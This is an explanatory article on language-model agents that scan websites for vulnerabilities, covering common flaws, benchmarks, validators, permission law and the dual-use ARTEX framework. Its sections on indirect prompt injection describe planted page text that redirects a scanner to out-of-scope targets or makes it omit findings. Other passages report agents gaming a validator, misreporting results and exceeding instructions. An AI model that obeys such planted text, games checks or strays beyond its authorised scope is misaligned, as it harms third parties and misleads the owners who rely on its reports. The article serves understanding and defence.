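# Web vulnerability scanning by language-model agents: dual use and redirection by injected prompts

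## Web vulnerability scanning and language-model agents

A web vulnerability scanner sends requests to a website and examines the responses for security flaws. Site owners use scanners to find and repair weak points, and intruders use them to find a way in. Programmers choose a conventional scanner's tests in advance. A scanning agent instead uses a language model, which repeatedly chooses a tool or request based on what the site has returned so far. The software around the model, called the harness, provides its tools and memory and sets its limits.

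A web vulnerability scan has long looked much the same whether the site's owner or an intruder ordered it, so a model asked to run one may have little evidence of who is behind the request. Using a language-model agent adds a new problem, because the agent chooses its next step partly from the text of the site it is testing, so anyone who can write on that site has some chance of steering it.

### Requests, responses and four common flaws

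Browsers and websites communicate through a protocol called HTTP, in which a client, such as a browser, sends a request and a server returns a response. According to MDN's *Overview of HTTP*, a request contains a method, usually a verb such as GET (fetch something) or POST (submit a form), and a path that identifies the page. Headers can add details, and a body can carry submitted data. The response contains a status code, which indicates whether the request succeeded, and usually a body, such as a web page. In MDN's example, a client requests a site's front page in French, and the server returns the page with the code 200, for success.

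HTTP keeps no link between one request and the next. Sites work around this with cookies, small pieces of data that the client sends back with each later request so that the server can recognise a customer who has logged in. The client is usually a browser, but MDN points out that it can be any program, such as a search engine's crawler. A scanner is one such program, and it can log in, fill in forms and send requests that no ordinary visitor would compose.

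Many web flaws arise because a server trusts what a client has sent. A small online bookshop can illustrate four of them.

Cross-site scripting occurs when a site places a visitor's input in a page without neutralising it, so that other visitors' browsers run the input as code. If the bookshop prints reviews as customers typed them, a reviewer could submit a script that turns the page green for everyone who opens it. The script runs with the same privileges as the shop's own scripts, as IEEE's *Cross-site Scripting* explains, so a malicious one could also read cookies or send requests in a visitor's name.

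Many sites use the language SQL to query their databases. SQL injection becomes possible when a site builds a query by pasting in a visitor's text. The database may then treat the text "as SQL instead of ordinary user data", in the words of MITRE, which maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. For example, a visitor could use a bookshop's search box to change the query itself, and the shop might list titles that it has not yet announced.

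A broken authorisation check lets a user do or see something that the site should not allow. PortSwigger's *Access control vulnerabilities and privilege escalation* separates authentication, which confirms who a user is, from access control, which limits what that user may do. The bookshop may correctly confirm a customer's identity but still show them a stranger's invoice when they change the invoice number in a web address by one. The training company TryHackMe, in *IDOR*, calls this an insecure direct object reference.

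In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a trusted machine send requests to places the attacker cannot reach directly. Suppose the bookshop lets customers supply the web address of a cover picture, which the shop's server then fetches. A customer could supply the address of a page on the shop's internal network, such as the stockroom printer's status page, and receive that page instead of a picture. MITRE describes the flaw as the server's failure to sufficiently check the destination.

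All four appear in the standard rankings of web and software weaknesses, but in very different positions. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) ranks broken access control first and now includes SSRF in that category. On average, 3.73% of the applications tested had at least one weakness of this kind. Cross-site scripting and SQL injection both fall under injection, which ranks fifth. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks narrower weaknesses, with cross-site scripting first, SQL injection second, missing authorisation fourth and SSRF twenty-second.

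### Scanning, exploitation and permission

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) describes a vulnerability scanner as checking only for the possible existence of a flaw. A scanner's findings can therefore be wrong. Exploitation, by contrast, confirms a flaw by using it.

Scanning is harder to distinguish from attacking on a live website than these definitions suggest. A scanner often has to send an input that resembles an attack to see how the site reacts, and Scarfone and colleagues describe scanners as submitting "attack patterns". They also warn that some scanners include denial-of-service tests, which can do serious harm to a host when inexperienced people run them.

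A penetration test is a planned exercise in which assessors imitate real attacks, both scanning for flaws and trying to exploit them. They usually look for combinations of flaws that give more access than any single one. Scarfone and colleagues divide the test into four phases. During planning, the parties set rules and goals and document management's approval, but do no testing. During discovery, the testers gather information and scan. During the attack phase, they try to exploit what they have found, and if they gain access, they return to discovery to examine what they can now reach. Reporting runs alongside the other three phases and normally ends in a document that lists the weaknesses, rates their risk and advises on repairs.

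An intruder could follow the same discovery and attack phases with the same tools. Unlike an intruder, testers obtain authorisation in the planning phase, meaning the owner's permission to test the system. (This is separate from a site's authorisation checks on its own users.) The scope of the permission is the set of hosts, accounts and actions it covers. The bookshop's owner might allow tests on a copy of the shop with two dummy customer accounts, but exclude its card-payment company's server. Some organisations also forbid particular techniques or restrict testing to certain hours.

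Owners can authorise tests only on what they control, and mistakes about this are easy to make. Scarfone and colleagues therefore advise assessors to verify, before testing, that the public addresses on a target list belong to the organisation. Assessors can check this in domain registration records, among other places.

### From fixed rules to a model that reads

A conventional scanner identifies the software on a host and looks up the version in a database of known vulnerabilities, or it submits a stored test input and compares the system's behaviour with a signature, a recorded pattern that marks a known flaw. It reports a finding when it gets a match. Some scanners also simulate an attacker's probing and report a flaw when the probe works.

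The method is fast, but Scarfone and colleagues report that signature-based tools in general have high rates of false positives (reports of flaws that do not exist) and false negatives (missed flaws). The database needs frequent updates. A scanner rates flaws one at a time, so it can label several as low-risk even when an intruder could combine them to break in. It also does not account for a system's purpose, and may mark down a file server for not encrypting passwords even if the server is public and uses none. A person with the right expertise has to interpret the results.

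A scanner that changes the invoice number in a request to an online bookshop may receive another customer's invoice. The shop returns it as a well-formed page with a success code, so neither the code nor the layout indicates a fault. Unless someone has written a rule for this particular shop, the scanner can detect the fault only by recognizing that the page is an invoice and that the name on it belongs to another customer.

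A language model can read the page for that kind of meaning. PortSwigger's *AI-powered scanner vulnerabilities*, teaching material from a company that makes web security testing tools, describes newer scanners that crawl sites and generate requests as older ones do, but use a model to interpret the responses, decide what to test next, and select the tools and construct the requests for that test. After recognising a stranger's invoice, the model might try the page of delivery addresses, because the same programmer may have forgotten the same check there. A conventional scanner would reach that page only if its fixed sequence led there.

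OWASP acknowledges that its data, drawn from more than 2.8 million applications, are largely limited to what the industry can test automatically, so it fills two of its ten categories from a survey of practitioners. The data therefore probably undercount flaws that depend on a site's purpose, and a language model that can read the site has the most to add in finding these flaws. How much it adds in practice depends on the agent's design and has to be measured.

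### The agent loop and prompt injection

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, set out a simple notation for agents that work on websites, and it fits a scanning agent without change. The user gives the agent a task, x. At each step t the agent receives an observation, oₜ, such as the text of a page or a screenshot, and produces an action, aₜ, such as a click or a new request. It chooses the action from the whole history up to that point:

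hₜ = {x, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ}

aₜ = A(hₜ)

Here A stands for the agent, meaning the model together with its harness. The action changes what the agent observes next, the new observation is added to the history, and the loop repeats until the scan ends.

In the bookshop, x might be the owner's order to test the copy of the shop and nothing else. The first observation, o₁, is the front page, and the agent's action a₁ is to open the search form. The form comes back as o₂, and a₂ is to open the page of a particular book. The third observation, o₃, is that page, complete with its customer reviews. The agent must now choose a₃ from

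h₃ = {x, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, o₃}.

The owner wrote x, the shop's staff wrote most of o₁ and o₂, and strangers wrote part of o₃. The model receives all of this text as one history, and Wang and colleagues observe that an agent has no reliable way to treat the user's words as instructions and the page's words as data.

Prompt injection exploits this. In direct prompt injection, the attacker changes the task itself, so the agent works from x′ instead of x. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves the user's task unchanged and plants instructions in content that the agent reads while working, which the agent then follows. A book reviewer who addresses a paragraph to any visiting scanner is attempting the indirect form. In the sequence PortSwigger describes for scanners, someone stores the text in a comment or blog post, the scanner collects it while crawling, the model takes it as an instruction,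 and the scanner sends requests or runs tools accordingly.

Prompt injection closely resembles SQL injection. In both, a system receives data and commands through the same channel, and an outsider's data acts as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the user's text separately, but a language model's context has no equally firm separation between instructions and data.

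Tests on ordinary web agents indicate that the weakness can be exploited in practice. Wang and colleagues planted instructions in OneStopMarket, an existing mock online shop, to test two browsing agents, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attack success rate for indirect injection, meaning the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's stated goal, ranged from 41.67% to 68.59% depending on the agent and model. These figures do not estimate the rate for current scanning agents, because the tested agents were shopping for a user rather than looking for flaws, and newer models have since replaced both of those tested.

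An attacker can, however, gain more by steering a scanner than by steering a shopping assistant. PortSwigger notes that scanners often run inside an organisation's internal network, hold logged-in sessions and can reach services closed to the public. An outsider who steers a scanner gains its access, much as an outsider gains a server's access through server-side request forgery (SSRF).

### Three separate problems

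Suppose the payment company excluded from the bookshop's scope finds an unwelcome test request in its logs. A scanning agent could have sent it for any of three reasons, and the log entry might look the same in each case.

If a user orders a scan without the website owner's permission, the scan is an intrusion, even if the agent does exactly what the user wanted and encounters no injected prompts.

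The agent may have left its scope without an injected prompt. The bookshop's owner had authorised a scan of the copy, but a checkout link led from the shop to the payment company's server, and the agent kept testing there because the next page looked like part of the same shop. In this case the task and the observations were sound, and the fault lies in A, the step from history to action.

Or a third party may have redirected the agent. Redirection is a change in an agent's targets, actions or report caused by injected instructions. The owner's order was again legitimate, but a review in o₃ contained an instruction to test the payment company, and the agent followed it. In other cases, the planted text alters only the report, for instance by causing the model to leave out a real flaw, so no stray request appears.

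These cases call for different remedies. A model that declines suspicious orders might stop the unauthorised scan, but it would not help the owner whose authorised agent has followed a link out of scope. Stripping hostile text from pages would deal with the planted review but not the other two cases. A network rule that blocks every address outside the scope would stop the request to the payment company, whether a misread link or a planted review prompted it. It would not stop an intruder who runs the agent on his own machine, because he sets the network rules there.

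## How an agent scans a website and how much it finds

Suppose the bookshop's owner orders an authorised scan of the copy of the shop. The copy has book pages with customer reviews, a checkout, and a staff area where employees edit the catalogue and process orders. The agent logs in, explores the pages, lists what a user can do there and guesses where a flaw may be. It then sends a test, reads the response, confirms the flaw and writes a report. Each stage depends on the results of earlier ones, so a small early error can waste hours later.

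### Logging in

Before the agent sends its first request, the harness gives it a task. In *ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark for penetration-testing agents, the task includes the authorised target, the focus of the test, the identities the agent may use and a budget. The bookshop's owner would supply the scope already described, a dummy staff account and a limit on time or cost.

To log in, the agent submits a name and password. If the shop accepts them, it returns a cookie that opens the pages behind the login. The agent then has to work out whether the login succeeded, and a program that reads status codes can get this wrong. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reported a successful login with a default password because the server had returned "200 OK". The server had rejected the password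 and redirected the agent to the login page, and the code meant only that this page had loaded. In the bookshop, the same error would make the report falsely state that a staff account has a guessable password, and it would leave the staff area unscanned.

Developers can avoid the problem by scripting the login for each site. Stafeev, Recktenwald and colleagues (2025) did this for every tool they compared in *YURASCANNER*.

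### Exploring the site and listing tasks

Stafeev and colleagues built YuraScanner, a tool that uses a language model to navigate a site. Conventional crawlers follow links at random or in the order they find them, so they seldom complete tasks whose steps must happen in sequence. One application the researchers tested had a cross-site scripting flaw in a form for creating coupons. To trigger it, a crawler had to follow three links, press a button, fill in the form and save it.

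YuraScanner starts by opening the site's first page and the pages one click away. It collects the labels of their menus, links and buttons and prompts GPT-4 to turn them into a list of tasks. For the bookshop, the labels might yield "write a review" for customers and "add a book", "edit a book" and "delete a book" for staff. YuraScanner also prompts GPT-4 to put adding before editing and editing before deleting, because the scanner cannot edit a book that does not exist.

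The scanner then works through the tasks one by one. At each step, ordinary code reduces the current page to its address, its title and a numbered list of the visible links, buttons and forms. GPT-4 receives this list with the task and the last six actions, and returns one of three commands: click an item, fill in and submit a form, or stop. Code carries out the command in a real browser. If the command is to fill in a form, a separate request to the model supplies the text for its fields. In the earlier notation, the reduced page is oₜ and the command is aₜ, but the model receives only a short, recent part of the history hₜ.

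Two of the researchers reviewed screenshots of every task on ten applications. The model had proposed 2,361 tasks, of which 1,818 (77%) matched something the application could do. Invalid tasks came mostly from pages with little context, such as a login page with a single button. YuraScanner completed 667 of the valid tasks and reached the second-to-last step in another 448. Stafeev and colleagues count both groups as successes and report a success rate of 61.3%, but YuraScanner fully completed only about 37% of the valid tasks.

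In 287 of the 703 failures, the application was in the wrong state, often because an earlier task had failed to create an item that the later one needed. In 244 the model gave up at once, and in 172 it chose a wrong step. A task that succeeds can also make later ones fail. In Leantime, a project-management application, YuraScanner correctly deleted the only user account, which locked it out and made every later task fail. The researchers dropped WordPress from the study because one input field contained a theme's entire documentation, which made the prompt too long for the model.

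YuraScanner's language model chooses the crawler's route through a site but does not choose the tests. Those come from the cross-site scripting engine of Black Widow, a conventional scanner from 2021, which enters stored test inputs into each form that the crawl has found. Each input contains a call to a function with a unique number, so if the call runs in the browser, the number identifies the input that got through.

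This makes Black Widow a good baseline, since the two tools differ mainly in how they crawl. Over four hours on each of 20 applications, YuraScanner found 12 previously unknown flaws and Black Widow found three. Two of these were found by both tools, so the total was 13. The researchers checked all the reports by hand and found no false positives. Eleven of YuraScanner's 12 flaws were in a single application, which the researchers did not name. Neither tool found anything in 17 of the 20 applications. The one flaw that only Black Widow found was in Leantime, and YuraScanner possibly missed it because of the lockout.

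Across ten applications, YuraScanner found 971 forms and Black Widow, an older crawler, found 1,130, with only 339 in common. About 14% of YuraScanner's forms were more than three steps from the starting page, and none of the conventional crawlers in the comparison reached those. A site owner would therefore do best to run both kinds of crawler.

### Forming a hypothesis and testing it

YuraScanner could not have found the invoice flaw in the bookshop. It tests only for cross-site scripting, and the shortened pages it uses omit most of the text that would show whose invoice is on the screen. A more complete scanning agent reads the page and uses the model to choose what to test.

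Such an agent logs in as the first dummy customer, opens an invoice and finds the invoice's number in the web address. It suspects that the shop checks whether a visitor is logged in but not whether the invoice belongs to that visitor. To test this, it requests the second dummy customer's invoice with the first customer's cookie. The shop returns a page, and the agent compares the name on it with the name on the first customer's account. If they differ, the agent has a suspected flaw and a request that appears to demonstrate it.

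Agents often fail early because they settle on the wrong place to look. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025), in *CVE-Bench*, found that agents focused too much on login forms, the first thing a visitor meets, and left other attacks untried. Lin and colleagues saw their own agent report minor misconfigurations in TinyPilot, a remote-control tool, and move on. In the same tool, 80% of the human testers found a flaw that let an outsider run commands on Windows machines, but the agent missed it.

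Lin and colleagues gave the agent hints of varying detail about four flaws it had missed, to see whether it lacked the skill or had only failed to look. It found each flaw with at least one level of hint. They concluded that the agent's main difficulty was recognising where a flaw might be, and that it could usually carry out the attack once it knew.

Agents also make errors when sending the test. In one of Zhu and colleagues' runs, the established tool sqlmap had already found an SQL injection flaw, but the supervising agent told its subordinate to write test inputs by hand, and 12 of them failed before the agents went back to sqlmap. Another agent scanned every port (numbered entry point for network services) on the target machine, although its instructions specified which one to use.

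Even when a test is correct, its result can be misinterpreted. Dolan-Gavitt's *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk from the 2025 Black Hat security conference, describes an agent that seemed to have read a password file on the target. A misplaced quotation mark had made the command run on the agent's own machine, so the file came from that machine instead.

### Confirming a finding

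The confirmation stage takes a suspected flaw and its evidence and determines whether the flaw is real. Dolan-Gavitt, who works at XBOW, a company that builds penetration-testing agents, reports that simply asking a language model to decide yields very many false positives because real flaws are rare.

His example is a medical test, but the calculation is the same for flaws. Suppose that one in every 10,000 things an agent checks is a real flaw, and that a model judges each of them correctly 99% of the time. When the model reports a flaw, the probability that it is real is

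P(flaw | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.01

If one in 10,000 candidates were a real flaw, about 99 in every 100 alarms would be false. The one in 10,000 is only an illustration, and the share of real flaws would be higher if the agent passed on only its likelier candidates. But even an accurate judge raises mostly false alarms when real flaws are rare enough.

XBOW's agents therefore have to supply evidence to a validator, which is a check outside the model that confirms or rejects a finding by reproducing its effect. XBOW writes its validators as ordinary code.

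One of the simplest checks is for an open redirect, a flaw that lets someone write a link that starts at a trusted site and sends the visitor elsewhere. The bookshop might return customers to the page they were on before they logged in, and take that page's address from the link. If it accepts outside addresses, a fraudster can circulate links to the real shop that send visitors to an imitation of it.

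An agent that claims to have found an open redirect submits a web address. The validator opens it in an automated browser and checks that the first address is on the target's host and the last is on an outside domain that XBOW has designated for the purpose. The first check prevents the agent from passing by submitting a page on the outside domain itself, and the second excludes ordinary redirects within the target's site.

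Confirming other flaws requires help from the site's owner. For server-side request forgery, XBOW sets up a small web server on the target's internal network and puts a long random string on it. If an agent outside the network returns the string, it must have made the target fetch it, because nobody could guess the string. A similar string in a database can confirm SQL injection. Where XBOW cannot plant anything, it may ask the agent for other evidence, such as two requests that should make the database pause for one second and for five. The validator sends both and measures the difference in response times.

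Dolan-Gavitt lists insecure direct object references, such as the bookshop's invoice flaw, among the flaws that are hard to validate automatically. Code can check that a page was returned, but not whether the user should be allowed to see it. A person can make this checkable by placing a random string on the second customer's invoice and giving the agent only the first customer's account. XBOW used strings that people had placed by hand to find an authorisation flaw in Redmine, a project-management application. Confirming such flaws, which language models are best placed to find, therefore still requires human preparation.

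Validators can also be wrong. Dolan-Gavitt describes three cases where an agent passed XBOW's cross-site scripting check without finding a flaw. In one, the check didn't verify the type of address submitted, and the agent used one that contained its own script and never contacted the target. Checks that use random strings are harder to cheat, but they can also confirm something that isn't a flaw, because some home-storage applications deliberately let their users read any file on the server.

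A designer also has to choose how much proof to require. To confirm that an agent can read arbitrary files, XBOW could ask for a single request that returns one well-known file, but this lets more false positives through. It could instead ask for a program that returns any file by name, but this would reject some real flaws that the agent could not exploit as fully. "Zero false positives" is therefore a goal, and XBOW comes closest to it when it can plant strings on the target.

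XBOW's agents attacked web applications from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software. They had access to the source code and made 100 attempts at each type of flaw on each package. By the time of the talk, the company had reported 174 vulnerabilities, 22 of which had received a number in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. About 650 more issues were pending. Dolan-Gavitt said the hardest part to automate was finding the software's maintainers and sending them reports.

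### Writing the report

In the last stage, the agent turns findings and logs into a report that the owner can act on. For the bookshop, the report should list the invoice page, the request that exposed the second customer's invoice, the random string as proof, and a suggested fix. Findings that no validator could check belong under a separate heading.

Models can introduce errors when they report vulnerabilities. For *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), two researchers read the security reports that several coding agents had written about website plugins. When an agent's stated number of findings differed from the number it described, they used their own count. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns of a more serious error, in which a model invents a location in the code or a condition for the attack and so makes harmless code look vulnerable.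 A second model reviewing the report may miss this error because the report can sway its judgement. The paper's system tries to run the attack in an isolated environment and, if it cannot, lists the unresolved conditions in the report.

### Success rates on benchmarks

Early results depended heavily on whether the agent was given a description of each vulnerability. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes tests by Fang and colleagues in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known vulnerabilities with these descriptions and 7% without them.

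Zhu and colleagues built CVE-Bench from 40 critical vulnerabilities published in May and June 2024, all in free, open-source web applications, and rebuilt each application in an isolated environment. The agents had to achieve any one of eight goals, such as logging in as an administrator or making the server send a request to a forbidden address. They received no information about the flaw in the "zero-day" condition and its public description in the "one-day" condition. All the agents used GPT-4o.

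With five attempts at each task, agents succeeded on up to 13% of the vulnerabilities in the zero-day condition and 25% in the one-day condition, according to the paper's results and conclusion. However, its introduction gives 13% for the one-day condition, and *CyberEvolver* (2026), which collects published scores, lists top scores of 10% and 12.5% for the original benchmark.

Some of the successes also relied largely on conventional software. One team of agents used sqlmap, which can find and exploit SQL injection by itself, for many of its zero-day exploits. An agent could also succeed by exploiting a different flaw from the one the task was about, because achieving any of the eight goals counted. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, broke into a payroll application this way, through the login form. This helps explain why AutoGPT did better without descriptions than with them.

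These scores are now out of date. *CyberEvolver* lists a score of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex on version 1.0 of CVE-Bench, taken from a February 2026 system card. Auditors had found faults in the benchmark's original evaluation design, which its makers corrected in version 2.0. Lenient grading may therefore account for part of the 90%, but it probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) separately measured how well eight agents could find, exploit and repair software flaws. They set up 25 real software systems with 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485, and gave the agents the source code and up to three attempts. The highest success rates were 12.5% for finding flaws, 67.5% for exploiting flaws that the researchers described to the agent, and 90% for repair. Not all of the systems were websites, and an outside scanner would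 not normally have the source code, so the detection rate does not apply directly to a scan like the bookshop's.

The detection task's scoring method is worth copying. An agent had to submit an exploit that worked on the current version of a system but failed on a version with one particular flaw repaired. For example, one system, Lunary, let users delete projects that belonged to someone else. If an agent's exploit can delete such a project before the repair but not after it, the exploit must depend on that flaw. Zhang and colleagues could apply this comparison only to flaws already in the benchmark, so an agent that found any other real flaw would mostly get no credit.

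In *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, solved 31 of 110 web exploitation tasks, or 28%, when one success in three attempts was enough. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 14.55% and Qwen 3.7 Max 12.42% when averaged over the attempts, a stricter measure that is not directly comparable with the 28%. Telling the agents which part of the application was vulnerable raised success rates by up to 21.81 percentage points. Attempts on the same application often produced different findings, and the agents still had trouble reaching flaws behind longer procedures, a problem YuraScanner was designed to solve.

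GPT-5.5 scored 28%, far below the 90% of the older GPT-5.3-Codex, but the two were tested on different benchmarks. The gap is due more to the tasks than to the models. Newer models have since come out, so the 28% probably understates what the best agents can do now.

### Agents and professionals on a live network

Benchmarks leave out much of what makes real testing difficult, such as having to search thousands of irrelevant machines with no assurance that any one of them has a flaw. Lin and colleagues tested agents alongside ten security professionals on a working university network of about 8,000 machines, and the test covered far more than websites. Each professional did up to ten hours of active work, and the researchers counted the first ten hours of work by their own agent, ARTEMIS. It runs several sub-agents in parallel and checks findings before submitting them.

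The table gives each tester's submissions. The numbers of valid findings follow from the percentages that Lin and colleagues report.

| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid findings |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 |
| Ten professionals together | 71 | 69 |

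Three other agents found nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it stalled. The agents that worked got 14 of their 41 submissions wrong, compared with 2 of 71 for the professionals. The version of ARTEMIS that used several models still came second overall, because the scoring rewarded severe and technically difficult flaws and did not penalize false reports.

Lin and colleagues report that the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but barely half of its findings were valid. The version that came second cost $59 an hour.

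Working from a command line gave the agents one clear advantage. Both versions of ARTEMIS exploited an old server whose outdated encrypted page would not open in the professionals' browsers. The agents could ignore the warning, but the professionals gave up and none of them managed to attack the server. The trial was also easier than a real attack would be, because the university's IT staff knew about it and approved actions that they would otherwise have blocked. The researchers acknowledge that they had too few testers for firm statistical conclusions.

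In the same study, the choice of harness mattered much more on a live network than on a benchmark. On Cybench, a collection of short security puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks in the ARTEMIS harness and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. Over ten hours on the university network, the same model scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent.

### What the numbers count

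Suppose the copy of the bookshop contains ten real flaws. An agent reports eight findings, of which five are real. Validators confirm four of those five, and no validator exists for the fifth. The agent's precision, the share of findings that are real, is 5/8 or 62.5%. Its recall, the share of real flaws that it found, is 5/10 or 50%. In practice nobody has a list of the ten flaws, so the owner would know only that the agent had reported eight findings and that four had passed a check.

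A benchmark reduces a scan to a single result. XBOW's public benchmark, for example, has 104 small web applications, each hiding a secret string that an agent can reach only by exploiting a flaw. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) notes that the string shows unambiguously whether an exploit worked. But the agent knows that a flaw exists, and false guesses don't lower its score. The paper also cautions that researchers often change the model when they introduce a new harness, so a higher score may come from either.

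*From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) evaluated penetration-testing agents finding by finding, which showed two things a pass-or-fail score would not: every configuration missed many flaws, and those that found more tended to report more false ones.

Whether a reproducible effect counts as a vulnerability depends partly on what the owner meant to allow. Stafeev and colleagues checked the flaws each scanner found by hand and reported them to the developers. Leantime's developers fixed theirs, while Moodle's replied that the flaw had no impact under their threat model.

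There is no general rate for how often scanning agents report vulnerabilities that don't exist. On the live network, 14 of 41 submissions were false, in a handful of runs with 2025 models. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that leading general-purpose models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of harmless code samples. Those models judged isolated functions and had no running site on which to check a suspected flaw. The paper also argues for specialised models, one of which performed best in its comparison.

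*From Controlled to the Wild* found that several scans of the same target could together uncover many more real flaws than one, because agents take a different path each time. False findings also accumulated, and some configurations produced so many that repeated scanning became impractical. The bookshop's owner could benefit from running the agent every week, as long as validators or an employee removed the false reports each time.

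## Why the same scan serves owners and intruders

Suppose the bookshop's owner runs the agent on the live shop every week, and a stranger runs the same agent on it. Both agents log in as ordinary customers, open an invoice, change the number in the web address by one and read the page that comes back. The two requests can be identical apart from the session cookie. They arrive from different network addresses, but testers and intruders can rent machines from the same cloud companies, so an unfamiliar address is weak evidence of an intrusion.

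The owner agreed to only one of these scans, but nothing in the requests shows which one. The owner's programmer then uses the finding about the invoice flaw to add the missing check, while the stranger uses it to download the invoices.

Both authorized testers and intruders have used ARTEX, a recent penetration-testing framework. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained* (2026), an operator gives it a target and an objective, and it divides the work among several agents that run existing security tools. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it for free in July 2026 for teams testing systems they own or have permission to assess. Intruders were using it by August, according to an FBI notice of 13 November reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). The developer withdrew the code in October and denied involvement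 in the attacks, but copies and a commercial version still circulate.

ARTEX has no language model of its own, so operators connect one. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, partly because the models showed no observable guardrails when attackers described their requests as penetration testing. Shivam reports that Check Point, a security company, counted 1,608 publicly reachable ARTEX dashboards in November. That count alone does not distinguish dashboards run by intruders from those run by authorised testers.

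### Permission in law and in bug-bounty rules

Computer-misuse law distinguishes testers from intruders by whether they have permission. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, people commit an offence if they make a computer do something to gain access to programs or data that they know they aren't authorised to access. Prosecutors need not prove damage or that the attempt succeeded. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers, among other things, intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The request for a stranger's invoice can therefore be routine work for the owner's tester and a crime for someone without permission.

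The law is less clear about scanning that stops short of access. In *Moulton v. VC3* (2000), a US federal court held that a port scan that did no damage had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A vulnerability scanner goes further when it submits inputs that resemble attacks, and one that confirms an SQL injection flaw by reading from the database has gained access in the ordinary sense of the word. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but companies can still sue.

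In a bug-bounty programme, a company gives strangers advance permission to test named systems and pays them for valid findings. The rules commonly forbid denial-of-service tests and restrict automated scanning. Many companies also promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Such a promise covers only the company's own systems, so the bookshop could not use one to authorise tests on its payment company's systems.

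Both statutes depend on what a person knew or intended, so they are awkward to apply when an agent strays from its target. If the owner's agent follows a checkout link and attacks the payment company, the owner may not have known about the attack or intended it. The payment company might still sue over any damage.

### Who gains when everyone can scan

The case for wide access to scanning agents depends on the owner's advantages over intruders. An owner has the source code and can scan a site before it opens, create test accounts, and plant strings that confirm a flaw. The owner can also repair the flaws the agent finds, and each repair stops every later intruder who would have used that flaw.

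On the other side, an intruder needs only one flaw, repairs take time, and many sites have nobody to make them. A small calculation shows how much the first of these points matters, and how far regular scanning can offset it. Suppose a site has n flaws and any one scan finds each of them with probability r, independently of other scans. The owner scans k times and repairs everything found, and then the intruder scans once. A given flaw helps the intruder only if all the owner's scans miss it and the intruder's does not, which has probability r(1 − r)ᵏ. The probability that the intruder finds at least one flaw is

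P = 1 − [1 − r(1 − r)ᵏ]ⁿ

With ten flaws and r = 0.5, the intruder succeeds 99.9% of the time if the owner has never scanned, 94% after one scan and 15% after five. A single scan removes half the flaws on average but barely protects the shop, while regular scanning protects it well. The formula assumes that the owner immediately repairs every flaw a scan finds; scanning without repairs gives no protection. It also assumes that scans are independent, but if the owner's agent misses the same flaw every time, an intruder with a different agent may find it.

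Lin and colleagues' university trial is good evidence that owners can use these tools, because the best agent found real flaws in a network already in daily use. Source code helps less than one might expect, since the agents in BountyBench had it and still missed most of the flaws. They were much better at repairing known ones.

A repair that passes a benchmark still has to reach the live system. For XBOW, reaching the maintainers was the hardest part to automate. In IT Brew's *Your AI cybersecurity scanner just found a billion vulnerabilities. Now what?*, Javed Hasan, chief executive of Lineage, doubts that organisations can catch up without automatic repair. He speaks as a vendor, and the article gives no repair times. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre now advises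 organisations to find and deal with flaws "within hours, not days", and to disconnect old systems that they cannot scan, patch or monitor effectively. A small shop with one part-time programmer is unlikely to manage that.

The ARTEX attacks support the point about neglected sites. The FBI considers the tool particularly effective against systems that get less attention than an organisation's main applications, such as supplier portals and legacy services. An intruder who will accept any victim can also tolerate many failures. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) cites the security company CrowdStrike's figures for one espionage group, which used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, a confirmed success rate of under 5%.

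One weak supplier can also expose many customers. ARTEX users attacked customers of ConnectWise's cloud-backup service and then tried to enter more than 2,250 connected organisations. iAfrica reports that the security company Huntress had identified at least 162 compromises. That figure is safer than Infosecurity Magazine's account of access to all the organisations, since NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) describes attempted sign-ins.

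Careful maintenance may also protect less than it used to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would break it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

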